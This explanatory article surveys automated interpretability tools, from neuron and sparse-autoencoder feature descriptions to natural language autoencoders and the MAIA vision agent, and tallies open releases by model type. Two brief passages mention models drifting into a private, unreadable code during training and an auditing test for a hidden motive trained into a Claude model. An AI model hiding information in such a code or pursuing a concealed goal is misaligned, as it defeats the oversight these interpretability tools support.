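# How far open automated interpretability tools reach beyond text transformers

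## How one model describes the parts of another

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to write plain-language descriptions of what the parts of another represent. For a long time, researchers wrote these descriptions by hand, looking through the inputs on which a part was most active and noting what those inputs had in common. Large models have far too many parts for that. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 examine the inputs and write the descriptions, and most later work is a variation on their procedure.

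The subject model is the model being studied, the explainer is the model that writes the descriptions, and a unit is whatever gets one description, such as a single neuron. Almost all open work has used subject models that process text. Whether the open tools can also describe units in vision models, recurrent models and models that take in both images and text depends on what the procedure requires of a unit.

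### Neurons, attention heads and features

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at a pronoun, for example, can pick up information from the name it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of inner values, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream.

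Those inner values are the neurons. A neuron has one number at each token, its activation. This makes it convenient to describe, because a researcher can colour every token in any text by how strongly the neuron responds. An attention head instead has a weight for every pair of positions and outputs a vector, so it has no single number by which to colour each token.

Individual neurons are hard to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in several contexts with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. The interference stays small because few concepts are present at once. If this is right, a single neuron's activation mixes many concepts, and directions are better units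 to describe than neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the subject model, encodes it as a much longer vector $f$, and decodes $f$ into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

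ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so the SAE rebuilds each $x$ from a few directions. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, and $f_i$ is how much of direction $i$ is in $x$. A direction together with its activation on each input is a feature, and all the features for one place in the model make up a dictionary.

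These equations apply whether or not $x$ came from a text model. They also leave the features unnamed, and a dictionary can have millions of them.

### The describe-and-score loop

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define the task in general terms in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Given any function $\phi$ that assigns a real number to the model's internal state on an input, the task is to find a description $h$ in ordinary language that lets someone predict $\phi$ on unseen inputs. Neurons and SAE features both fit this definition. Choi and colleagues work at Transluce, a research lab that builds open tools for understanding AI systems, and they applied the loop to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta.

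The loop starts with exemplars, the inputs on which a unit is most active. Transluce ran Llama over about a million chat conversations plus ten billion tokens of web text, in excerpts of at most 95 tokens, and kept the top excerpts for each neuron. The team had split the corpus into three equal parts so that they could test each description on text the explainer had not seen. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and the team collected excerpts for both extremes. The two extremes are sometimes related. For example, one neuron reached its highest values on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its lowest on mentions of Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

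Next, the explainer gets a sample of the exemplars and is asked what they share. The layout of this prompt affects how well the explainer does. OpenAI's version listed every token beside its activation value. Choi and colleagues found that explainers handled this format badly, so they put brackets around the active tokens in the running text instead. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models and research tools, marks exemplars in much the same way. In one of its examples, the marked passages are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a reader would guess that they are all English idioms. EleutherAI also tried having the explainer reason in stages. The explainer first lists a few notable tokens, then writes down what the examples share, then lists the tokens that the neuron makes more likely to come next, and finally writes the explanation.

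Then comes the score. A further model, the simulator, gets the description and some held-out text, and predicts the unit's activation at every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose that the description is "references to rain" and the held-out text has five tokens.

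| Token | The | cold | rain | and | hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The means are 2.8 and 2. The products of the deviations add up to 40, and the squared deviations add up to 60.8 and 34, so $r = 40/\sqrt{60.8 \times 34} \approx 0.88$. That is a high score for a description that largely missed "hail". If the simulator had given "hail" a 0, the score would still have been 0.71. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so halving every prediction would not change the score.

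A real test combines many more tokens. For each unit, Transluce used the 20 excerpts from the held-out text that activated it most strongly, plus 5 random ones. The random excerpts penalize vague descriptions, because a description that fits everything leads the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

The scores help separate good descriptions from bad ones. For neuron 8,883 in layer 31, the exemplars included a shareholder notice in capital letters, a Russian chatbot answer, a software bug record and a sentence in Italian. The explainer wrote several candidate descriptions. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which someone skimming the exemplars could easily have accepted, scored 0.01. A guess about capitalised letters, especially A and B, scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments ("ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and so on) scored 0.86.

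Little of this method depends on text, though text makes each step easiest to arrange. Collecting exemplars requires one activation value per input, or per part of an input. Describing them requires an explainer that can process the exemplars and identify where the unit was active. Scoring requires a model that can use a description to make a prediction on a new input.

### Detection, fuzzing and what a good score leaves out

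Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for each token. The prompted version also needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to each possible answer, which most proprietary models do not expose, as Choi and colleagues point out. EleutherAI's pipeline mostly relies on two tests that need less compute and turn scoring into yes-or-no questions.

In detection, the scorer gets the description and a set of whole excerpts, and judges which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The marks are sometimes on the tokens where the unit was active and sometimes on others. Either score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing scores about 50% when the two classes are the same size. The tests catch different mistakes. If a unit responds to the word "shall" in contracts, the description "legal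 documents" would do well at detection, because the excerpts that activate the unit are legal documents, but badly at fuzzing, because it doesn't distinguish "shall" from the other words in them.

These scores all concern the input side, meaning when a unit is active. But units that are active at the same times can have quite different effects on what the model does next. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work at OpenAI, whose announcement illustrated the problem with a neuron that is active on full stops. Its activity might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's pipeline, addresses this with intervention scoring, which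 involves changing a feature's activation and rating how interpretable the effects are. Paulo and colleagues found that this method accounts for some features that the input-side methods miss.

There is also reason to doubt the input-side scores even as measures of how well descriptions predict activation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own scoring rated as well explained. As predictions of when the neuron would be active, these descriptions had a precision of 0.64, meaning that the neuron was inactive in roughly a third of the cases where its description implied activity. Part of the reason they scored well anyway is probably that an over-broad description has few chances to be wrong when most of the test excerpts come from the top of a unit's activation range. Choi and colleagues acknowledge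 a related gap in their own work: the behaviour a researcher wants to understand sometimes depends on moderate activations, well below those in the exemplars that the explainer saw.

### Prompting an explainer, training one, or letting it experiment

OpenAI prompted GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and released all 307,200 descriptions along with the code. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI remarked that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Human-written explanations were better than GPT-4's. Scores rose with the capability of the explainer, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the activations. They fell as the model being explained got larger, possibly because later layers are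 harder to explain.

EleutherAI's pipeline also prompts a general model, but an open-weight one, and it describes SAE features instead of neurons. Llama-3 70B was both explainer and scorer in most of its early experiments. According to the abstract of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the team tested the pipeline on SAEs of various sizes and designs from two open-weight language models and introduced five new scoring techniques. The code is public under the name Delphi, so someone with a model, an SAE and some computing time can use it to produce their own descriptions.

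Transluce fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to describe neurons. The original GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons, and the team used the description with the highest simulation score for each neuron as training data. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the team again kept the best. Llama has 458,752 of these neurons, 14,336 in each of 32 layers, and the team labelled their positive and negative directions separately. The average score rose with the number of candidates along an almost perfect power law, so the team could predict how much a given amount of extra computation would raise the score.

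On a subset that people had also labelled, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. I would not compare these numbers with OpenAI's.

The two teams used different simulators, subject models and test excerpts. The margin over the human labels also needs some care, because the pipeline selects for simulation score. Choi and colleagues call the two sets of labels qualitatively similar.

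Transluce later distilled the explainer into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. It released the model under the MIT licence as *llama_8b_explainer*. Newer models on Transluce's release page extend the approach from neurons to features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a simulator scores their explanations by correlation, as before.

An explainer can also be an agent that runs experiments. MAIA, which works on vision models, creates its own test inputs and revises its hypothesis after seeing how the unit responds. The choice of explainer affects how easily a tool can be applied to a new kind of subject model. A prompted general model can work with any kind of exemplar it can take as input, but Transluce's explainer was trained on marked-up text excerpts and would need new training data for anything else.

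### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that uses no exemplars and, in a sense, no units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models to translate a whole residual-stream vector into text and back. The independent researcher Slava Chalnev had nearly the same idea at about the same time.

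The activation verbalizer is a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and the method puts the activation vector $h$ in the place of that token's embedding. The verbalizer then generates an explanation $z$. The activation reconstructor is another copy of the subject model, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. It takes in only the text of $z$ and outputs a guess at the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error

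$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\big].$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to $h$. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it recovers $h$ perfectly.

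This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could settle on a private code. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the team started both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text excerpts and added a penalty that discourages drift. The fraction is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowers reconstruction only slightly, which is decent evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

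Editing an explanation can also change what the subject model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The team rewrote that explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time.

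The main weakness is confabulation. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes hold up better than specific details, and that claims which recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the input text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent examination, does not call even an implausible explanation false, because it cannot be ruled out that the model was computing something similar.

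Still, the explanations can be informative enough to act on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors had to uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditors had no access to the training data. Those with the paper's tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and those without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time.

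The Claude versions are not public. The paper gives training details for the open model Gemma-3-27B. The released weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where kitft's *NLA Models* lists four pairs. Each pair covers a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through its subject model.

| Subject model | Layer covered | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 48 |
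| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 80 |

The reconstruction score for Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 0.752, measured on its training data. The Gemma models can take images as input, but the training recipe uses activations from written text and chat.

Other people have begun to add to the list. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports about 78% of variance explained at layer 42. anicka's *NLA Activation Verbalizer* covers all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B with one verbalizer, though this version has had only the supervised stage of training. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an unfinished attempt at Gemma-4-26B-A4B, warns that different definitions of variance explained can shift the figure by about ten percentage points, which makes results from different projects hard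 to rank.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* finds that the open versions mostly describe surface properties of the text, and that the published Claude examples seem much better. Possible causes are the open versions' weaker base models and different reinforcement learning algorithm, but nobody seems to have separated their effects.

A natural language autoencoder describes one vector at one token in one context, so it does not by itself produce a dataset of lasting labels for units such as neurons. It may still be possible to use one to label SAE features. Neuronpedia hosts SAE features and their labels, along with the natural language autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, written for the site, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed the verbalizer the directions of SAE features as if they were activations, and some of the resulting explanations matched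 the features' top exemplars. When they used the reconstructor to turn existing labels into vectors, the vectors almost always matched the features' directions poorly. Lin and Chanin call the experiment very unscientific and say that they have no idea why the labelling sometimes works.

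## What counts as coverage, and what has been released

When a project lists a model as supported, it may mean only that some software can read the model's activations. Someone who wants to look up what a feature represents needs more than that. Coverage comes in five levels, which people often confuse:

1. Software can read the model's activations.
2. Someone has published a dictionary for the model.
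3. The features in that dictionary have written descriptions.
4. The descriptions have scores.
5. There is a trained explainer for the model.

A release can skip levels. A neuron dataset skips the second because neurons come with the model, and a natural language autoencoder reaches the fifth without a dictionary.

### From readable activations to trained explainers

Reading activations is now fairly routine for open-weight language models. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes interp-engine, the software that runs Neuronpedia's models. It can read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model, and its developers have checked its outputs on more than 50 models against other software. Attaching an SAE is easy too. According to the documentation of SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, an SAE works on any array of activations with the right dimension, whatever the architecture.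 An SAE for one model will therefore also accept vectors from an unrelated model of the same width, but the output will probably mean very little.

OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, seems to stop at the second level. The Hugging Face page *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* offers SAEs for the model's residual stream, each with a settings file and a set of weights. A user could load one, run a sentence through the model, and learn, for example, that feature 417 has an activation of 3.1 at the word "therefore". But they would find no published description of that feature, and therefore no score for one. Neuronpedia's October 2026 list does not include the model, and Transluce's explainer and the released natural language autoencoders are for other models.

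The user could write the descriptions with a pipeline such as Delphi, at their own expense, or try to reuse labels from Neuronpedia's dictionary for the base model, Olmo 3 7B. Reuse might work, because *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) made its dictionaries for chat models by fine-tuning the ones for the base models, and it cites earlier work in which most features survived that step. But the labels were written for the base model's features, so someone would have to check them against exemplars from the reasoning model before relying on them.

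A released description is usually one short phrase. For example, Neuronpedia's description of feature 16,305 in a layer-17 dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B is "phrases and contexts that indicate availability or entry to resources and services". GPT-4o-mini wrote it using a method called oai_token-act-pair. The name suggests OpenAI's prompt layout, which Choi and colleagues found explainers handled badly. The description may still be right, but checking it requires a score.

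Scores on release pages often rate something else, though. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* is the page for a dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and it includes a "cross entropy loss score" of 0.99. The model's prediction loss is normally 2.94. It rises to 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and to 12.44 when the activation is ablated, or knocked out. The score is the share of the damage that the SAE avoids:

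$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94} \approx 0.99$$

This is good evidence that the dictionary keeps what the model needs at that layer, but the result would be the same even if every written description were wrong. Goodfire, an interpretability company, assessed its features in another way, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how well they steered the model's behaviour.

Even scores that do rate descriptions are hard to compare across projects. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists ten studies that use simulation scores and one that uses detection and fuzzing. Cost is another obstacle, since writing descriptions with a frontier model can be expensive and, according to Lin and Chanin, scoring them costs even more.

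Trained explainers have the narrowest reach. Transluce trained its explainer on one model's neurons, and most of the released natural language autoencoders read a single layer. It may be possible to use an explainer on a model it wasn't trained for. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the June 2026 newsletter on Neuronpedia's blog, reports that the contributor Francesco Zaffino learned a map between two models' activations, then used one model's autoencoder to explain the other's SAE features.

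### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases cover more places in a model than almost any other open release. The first, from 2024, has SAEs for three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, and in selected layers of the 27B model. Gemma Scope 2 does the same for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

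Gemma Scope 2 also has transcoders for every layer. An SAE rebuilds the vector that it takes in. A transcoder takes in the residual stream $x$ just before an MLP layer and tries to predict what the layer will output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. A transcoder's features represent steps in the MLP layer's computation, whereas an SAE on the same layer's output would only break down the result. Some versions add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to handle the linear part of the layer's behaviour, and the features account for the rest.

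| Type of dictionary | What it takes in | What it rebuilds | Where in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | The stream after the MLP layer | The same vector | Every layer |
| MLP-output SAE | The MLP layer's output | The same vector | Every layer |
| Attention-output SAE | The outputs of all heads in a layer, joined together | The same vector | Every layer |
| Transcoder | The stream before the MLP layer | The MLP layer's output | Every layer |
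| Crosscoder | Activations from four layers | Activations at the same or later layers | Four layers per model |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs from all layers | MLP outputs at all layers | The 270M and 1B models only |

There are many dictionaries because each type comes in several versions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and two levels of sparsity for every layer. Each layer therefore has four SAEs for each of the three places, plus eight transcoders, since those come with and without the linear term. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so there are 1,240 dictionaries for the base model and as many again for the instruction-tuned one. Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, have further sizes. Users can tell the places apart by folder name, such as resid_post, attn_out, mlp_out and transcoder on the model card for *gemma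 scope 2 4b it*.

The larger Gemma 3 models can take images, but McDougall and colleagues used only text to train their dictionaries. They trained the base-model dictionaries on text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3, and fine-tuned the others on chats.

The weights also came well before the descriptions. Those for Gemma 2 27B date from 2024, but Neuronpedia added its first dashboards for that model, covering layers 10, 22 and 34, only in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. A dashboard is a page that shows a feature's exemplars and its description, if it has one. The delay was shorter for Gemma Scope 2. At the end of January 2026, users could browse more than 64 million features across the ten models, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues,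 2026). The weights were final by then, but the team was still uploading dashboards and descriptions for some models and hoped to finish by mid-February.

Scores are even scarcer. McDougall and colleagues scored descriptions with a test much like detection, but they show results only for residual-stream features at four layers of the base Gemma 3 1B model. The paper gives no scores for the attention-output or MLP-output dictionaries, or for the transcoders. Among the residual-stream features, those active less often tended to score higher.

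### A census of released descriptions

No single list covers everything, so the table below puts three counts side by side.

The first uses Neuronpedia's front page as of 14 October 2026, which listed 40 models and 35 releases. The count by place relies on each release's title, or on Neuronpedia's posts and the developers' pages where those name the place. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, for instance, names each dictionary after a point in the residual stream. Many titles don't include the place, and some releases aren't dictionaries, so just over half of the entries are in the last row.

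The second count is of the 14 newly labelled dictionaries in Lin and Chanin's table of 9 June 2026. Their names and layer numbers show which part of the model each one reads. The third count is of the 16 studies that Feldhus and Kopf compare in their 2025 survey, sorted by what they describe. Two studies describe both neurons and SAE features, so they appear twice.

| | Neuronpedia, October 2026 | Lin and Chanin, June 2026 | Feldhus and Kopf, 2025 |
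|---|---|---|---|
| **Input type** | | | |
| Language models, some of which also take images | 40 models | 14 dictionaries | 16 studies |
| Vision-only models | 0 | 0 | Outside the survey's subject |
| **Architecture** | | | |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2 models | 0 | 0 |
| Mamba models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Place in the model** | | | |
| Residual stream | 9 releases | 14 dictionaries | Not separated |
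| MLP layers | 2 releases (transcoders) | 0 | 4 studies (neurons) |
| Attention | 3 releases | 0 | 2 studies (heads) |
| Several places | 3 releases | 0 | Not separated |
| Other, or place unclear | 18 releases | 0 | 10 studies (SAE features), 2 (circuits) |

A researcher who relies on Neuronpedia, the largest open site for feature descriptions, won't find a vision-only model or a Mamba model there. Neuronpedia specialises in language models, though, and vision dictionaries are available elsewhere, for example through the toolkit Prisma. Feldhus and Kopf also set out to survey language models, so the zeros for vision in their table don't show how much vision work exists. They mention several earlier methods for describing vision neurons.

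The first row has a different problem, because a model's input type doesn't determine what its dictionary learned from. *MMDiff* has dictionaries for PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, which take both images and text. The dictionaries cover the residual stream at every layer of the language model, but the training loss left out the image positions. Counting by model would put them under vision and language, though their features come from text positions.

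Entries on the front page can also differ widely in coverage. Of the two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b has a labelled dictionary, but none of the 35 release titles mentions one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of the three attention releases, HeadVis, is a viewer for attention patterns.

And the front page is incomplete. It leaves out the dictionary that Han, in *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, contributed for layer 25 of that model, although the site still hosts it. It lists a release for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B without including that model among the 40. The front page also offers a search over 50 million features and vectors, which is fewer than the January figure for Gemma Scope 2 alone. The counts are good enough to show which kinds of coverage are common, but I wouldn't use them to estimate the total number of descriptions. <br>

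### Do text MLP features dominate?

By all three counts, most released descriptions are of units in text models. Among the descriptions of neurons, most are of MLP neurons. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL and Transluce's of Llama-3.1-8B both cover MLP neurons, as do all four neuron studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table.

Recent labelling of SAE features has mostly covered the residual stream. All 14 dictionaries in the June table read it, each at one layer, usually near the middle of the model. Together they have about a million features. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for several places in the model, but when Neuronpedia refreshed its Gemma Scope labels in November 2025, all 29 dictionaries it listed with new labels were for the residual stream, including the three for Gemma 2 27B.

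Published weights, by contrast, cover the MLP layer more than the residual stream. Gemma Scope 2 has 20 dictionaries for a typical layer: four for the residual stream, four for attention outputs, and 12 for the MLP layer, either as SAEs on its output or as transcoders. MLP dictionaries are therefore plentiful at the second level of coverage, while the residual stream leads among the batches people have recently chosen to label. The January total of 64 million features doesn't settle the overall balance, because it combines SAEs and transcoders.

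### Is a residual-stream dictionary enough?

If labels are going to the residual stream anyway, it may not matter much that nobody has described the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or the recurrent layers in Mamba. The argument for this starts from how the stream works. In a transformer, the stream after layer $L$ is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP layer add at layer $l$. An early layer can influence a later one only through this sum. Mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba layers add their results to a stream in the same way, so one kind of SAE fits all of these models. There is a practical advantage too. Lin notes that the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, gives access only to the residual stream.

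I think this argument is right about what a dictionary can be trained on, but weaker on what we could learn about the architecture from the descriptions, because the stream is a sum and we can't tell from the total where its parts came from. Before the bias and the nonlinearity, the SAE computes feature $i$ by multiplying the stream by a vector $w_i$. Suppose the result is 5 for two different sentences. In the first, 4 of the 5 might come from an expert in layer 6, and in the second, from an attention head in layer 9. The feature has the same activation in both cases and gets the same description.

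A defender can answer that the sum is linear, so it is possible to work out each component's share:

$$w_i \cdot x_L = w_i \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (w_i \cdot a_l + w_i \cdot m_l)$$

In a mixture-of-experts model, $m_l$ splits further into the outputs of the chosen experts. This decomposition recovers a lot, but it requires access to each component's output and credits only components that write to the stream directly. If a head in layer 3 retrieved a person's name and the MLP in layer 6 used it to write the feature, the MLP would get all the credit. The decomposition also explains one feature at a time. An expert may contribute to thousands of features, and someone would still have to find the pattern in a list of its contributions.

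Transcoders are better suited to tracing these steps. McDougall and colleagues point out that, with the attention patterns held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features are linear, which makes it much easier to follow an effect from one layer to the next. They add that a model can spread a single feature over more than one layer, so SAEs trained on each layer separately may give an incomplete picture. In their tests, cross-layer transcoders explained a given share of the influence on a prediction with fewer features than single-layer transcoders did.

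It is also unclear how much of what the model represents is missing from a residual-stream dictionary. McDougall and colleagues found that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss more for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs, although the SAEs left a similar share of variance unexplained in each case. This is roughly what one would expect, since an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far, while an error in one layer's output affects only what that layer adds.

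A simpler limitation of the dictionaries in the June table is that each covers only one layer. The argument from the sum applies only to layers that have already written to the stream. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, and its labelled dictionary reads the stream at layer 11, when about half have yet to write to it. A suite like Gemma Scope 2 avoids this by covering every layer.

Even Gemma Scope 2 doesn't provide descriptions of individual attention heads. Its attention dictionaries extract features from the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, so a feature can draw on several heads, each of which can contribute to many features.

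## How MAIA explains a vision unit by running experiments

Neuronpedia lists no vision-only models, but there are tools for describing their units. Most look for what a fixed set of example images has in common. The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) also generates new images to test possible explanations. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues describe it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). They built it at MIT by giving a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, the tools a human researcher would use to study a neuron.

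### The agent and its tools

The explainer is GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model. It writes short Python programs, and MAIA's software runs them and returns the results as numbers and images.

MAIA's programs access the subject model through the System class, which selects one unit by model, layer and number. A unit in a vision model often has a map of activations, because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image. MAIA takes the highest value on the map as the unit's activation for that image. It also returns a copy of the image with everything darkened except the most active region, which marks that region the way brackets mark active tokens in the input to text explainers.

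A second class, Tools, has the functions for running experiments:

| Tool | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| dataset_exemplars | Finds the 15 images that activate the unit most | ImageNet's validation set, a large collection of labelled photographs |
| text2image | Generates images from prompts that the agent writes | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| edit_images | Generates an image, then changes something in it | InstructPix2Pix |
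| describe_images, summarize_images | Describes the active regions, or what they share | A fresh copy of GPT-4V |
| log_experiment | Keeps results available for later steps | The agent's own choice of what to record |

The fresh copy of GPT-4V has not seen the agent's hypotheses, so it is less likely to find what the agent was hoping for.

The agent is instructed to list several hypotheses, write an experiment to test them, look at the results and revise the list. It repeats this until it is confident, then writes a longer description and a short label. If the unit responds to unrelated things, the description should join them with "OR". The task is defined only by text in the prompt, so someone can rewrite that text to use the same tools for other questions about a model.

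### Chins or neckties?

The MIT CSAIL article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA studied one neuron. The agent first fetched exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It hypothesized that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties, then generated and edited images to test each hypothesis. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation, though the article doesn't give the size of the increase.

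An explainer that had seen only the exemplars could reasonably have written "chins and necks of people in formal clothes", since every exemplar fits it. That description might also score well on new photographs, because chins and ties tend to appear together in them. More photographs of the same kind would do little to show which explanation is right, because the two make the same prediction for nearly all of them.

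The edit separates the two explanations. It compares

$$\Delta = a(\text{face with a bow tie}) - a(\text{the same face without one}),$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation. If the neuron responded only to chins, $\Delta$ would be about zero, because the chin is in both images. The activation went up, so a description that mentions only chins is wrong.

This doesn't prove that a tie is enough, because the edited image also has a human face and the neuron might need both. The agent can check by putting the tie somewhere else, and Rott Shaham and colleagues show it generating a bow tie on a pet as well as one on a child. In another experiment, the agent added antelope horns to a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any set of photographs.

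The comparison also assumes that the edit changes only the tie, which an image editor can't guarantee. MAIA intervenes on the image rather than the neuron, so these experiments don't show the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. Input-side scores for text units have the same limitation. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) make a similar criticism of how the MIT team scored its descriptions.

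### Results on 300 real neurons

The team tested MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units from each of three models. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network trained to classify images from labels. CLIP's image encoder is a convolutional network trained to match images with text. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels. It splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

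The team compared MAIA with MILAN, a captioning model that describes a fixed set of exemplars, and with eight interpretability researchers, who labelled a quarter of the units using the same tools as MAIA. The researchers typically needed about 7 interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for hard ones.

The score comes from new images. Suppose a description is "intricate masks":

1. GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly, such as "A Venetian mask", and seven for unrelated images, such as "A red bus".
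2. It does the same for the descriptions from the other two methods, which makes a pool of 42 prompts.
3. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit best and the seven that fit worst.
4. The image generator DALL-E 3 makes the pictures, and the team records the unit's average activation on each group.

A good description should lead to high activations on the first group and low ones on the second. The shared pool helps catch incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but one method noticed only the trains, GPT-4 may pick another method's dog prompts as unrelated to that description. The images generated from those prompts will then activate the unit. But if every method missed the dogs, the pool will probably contain no dog prompts, and the score won't reflect the mistake.

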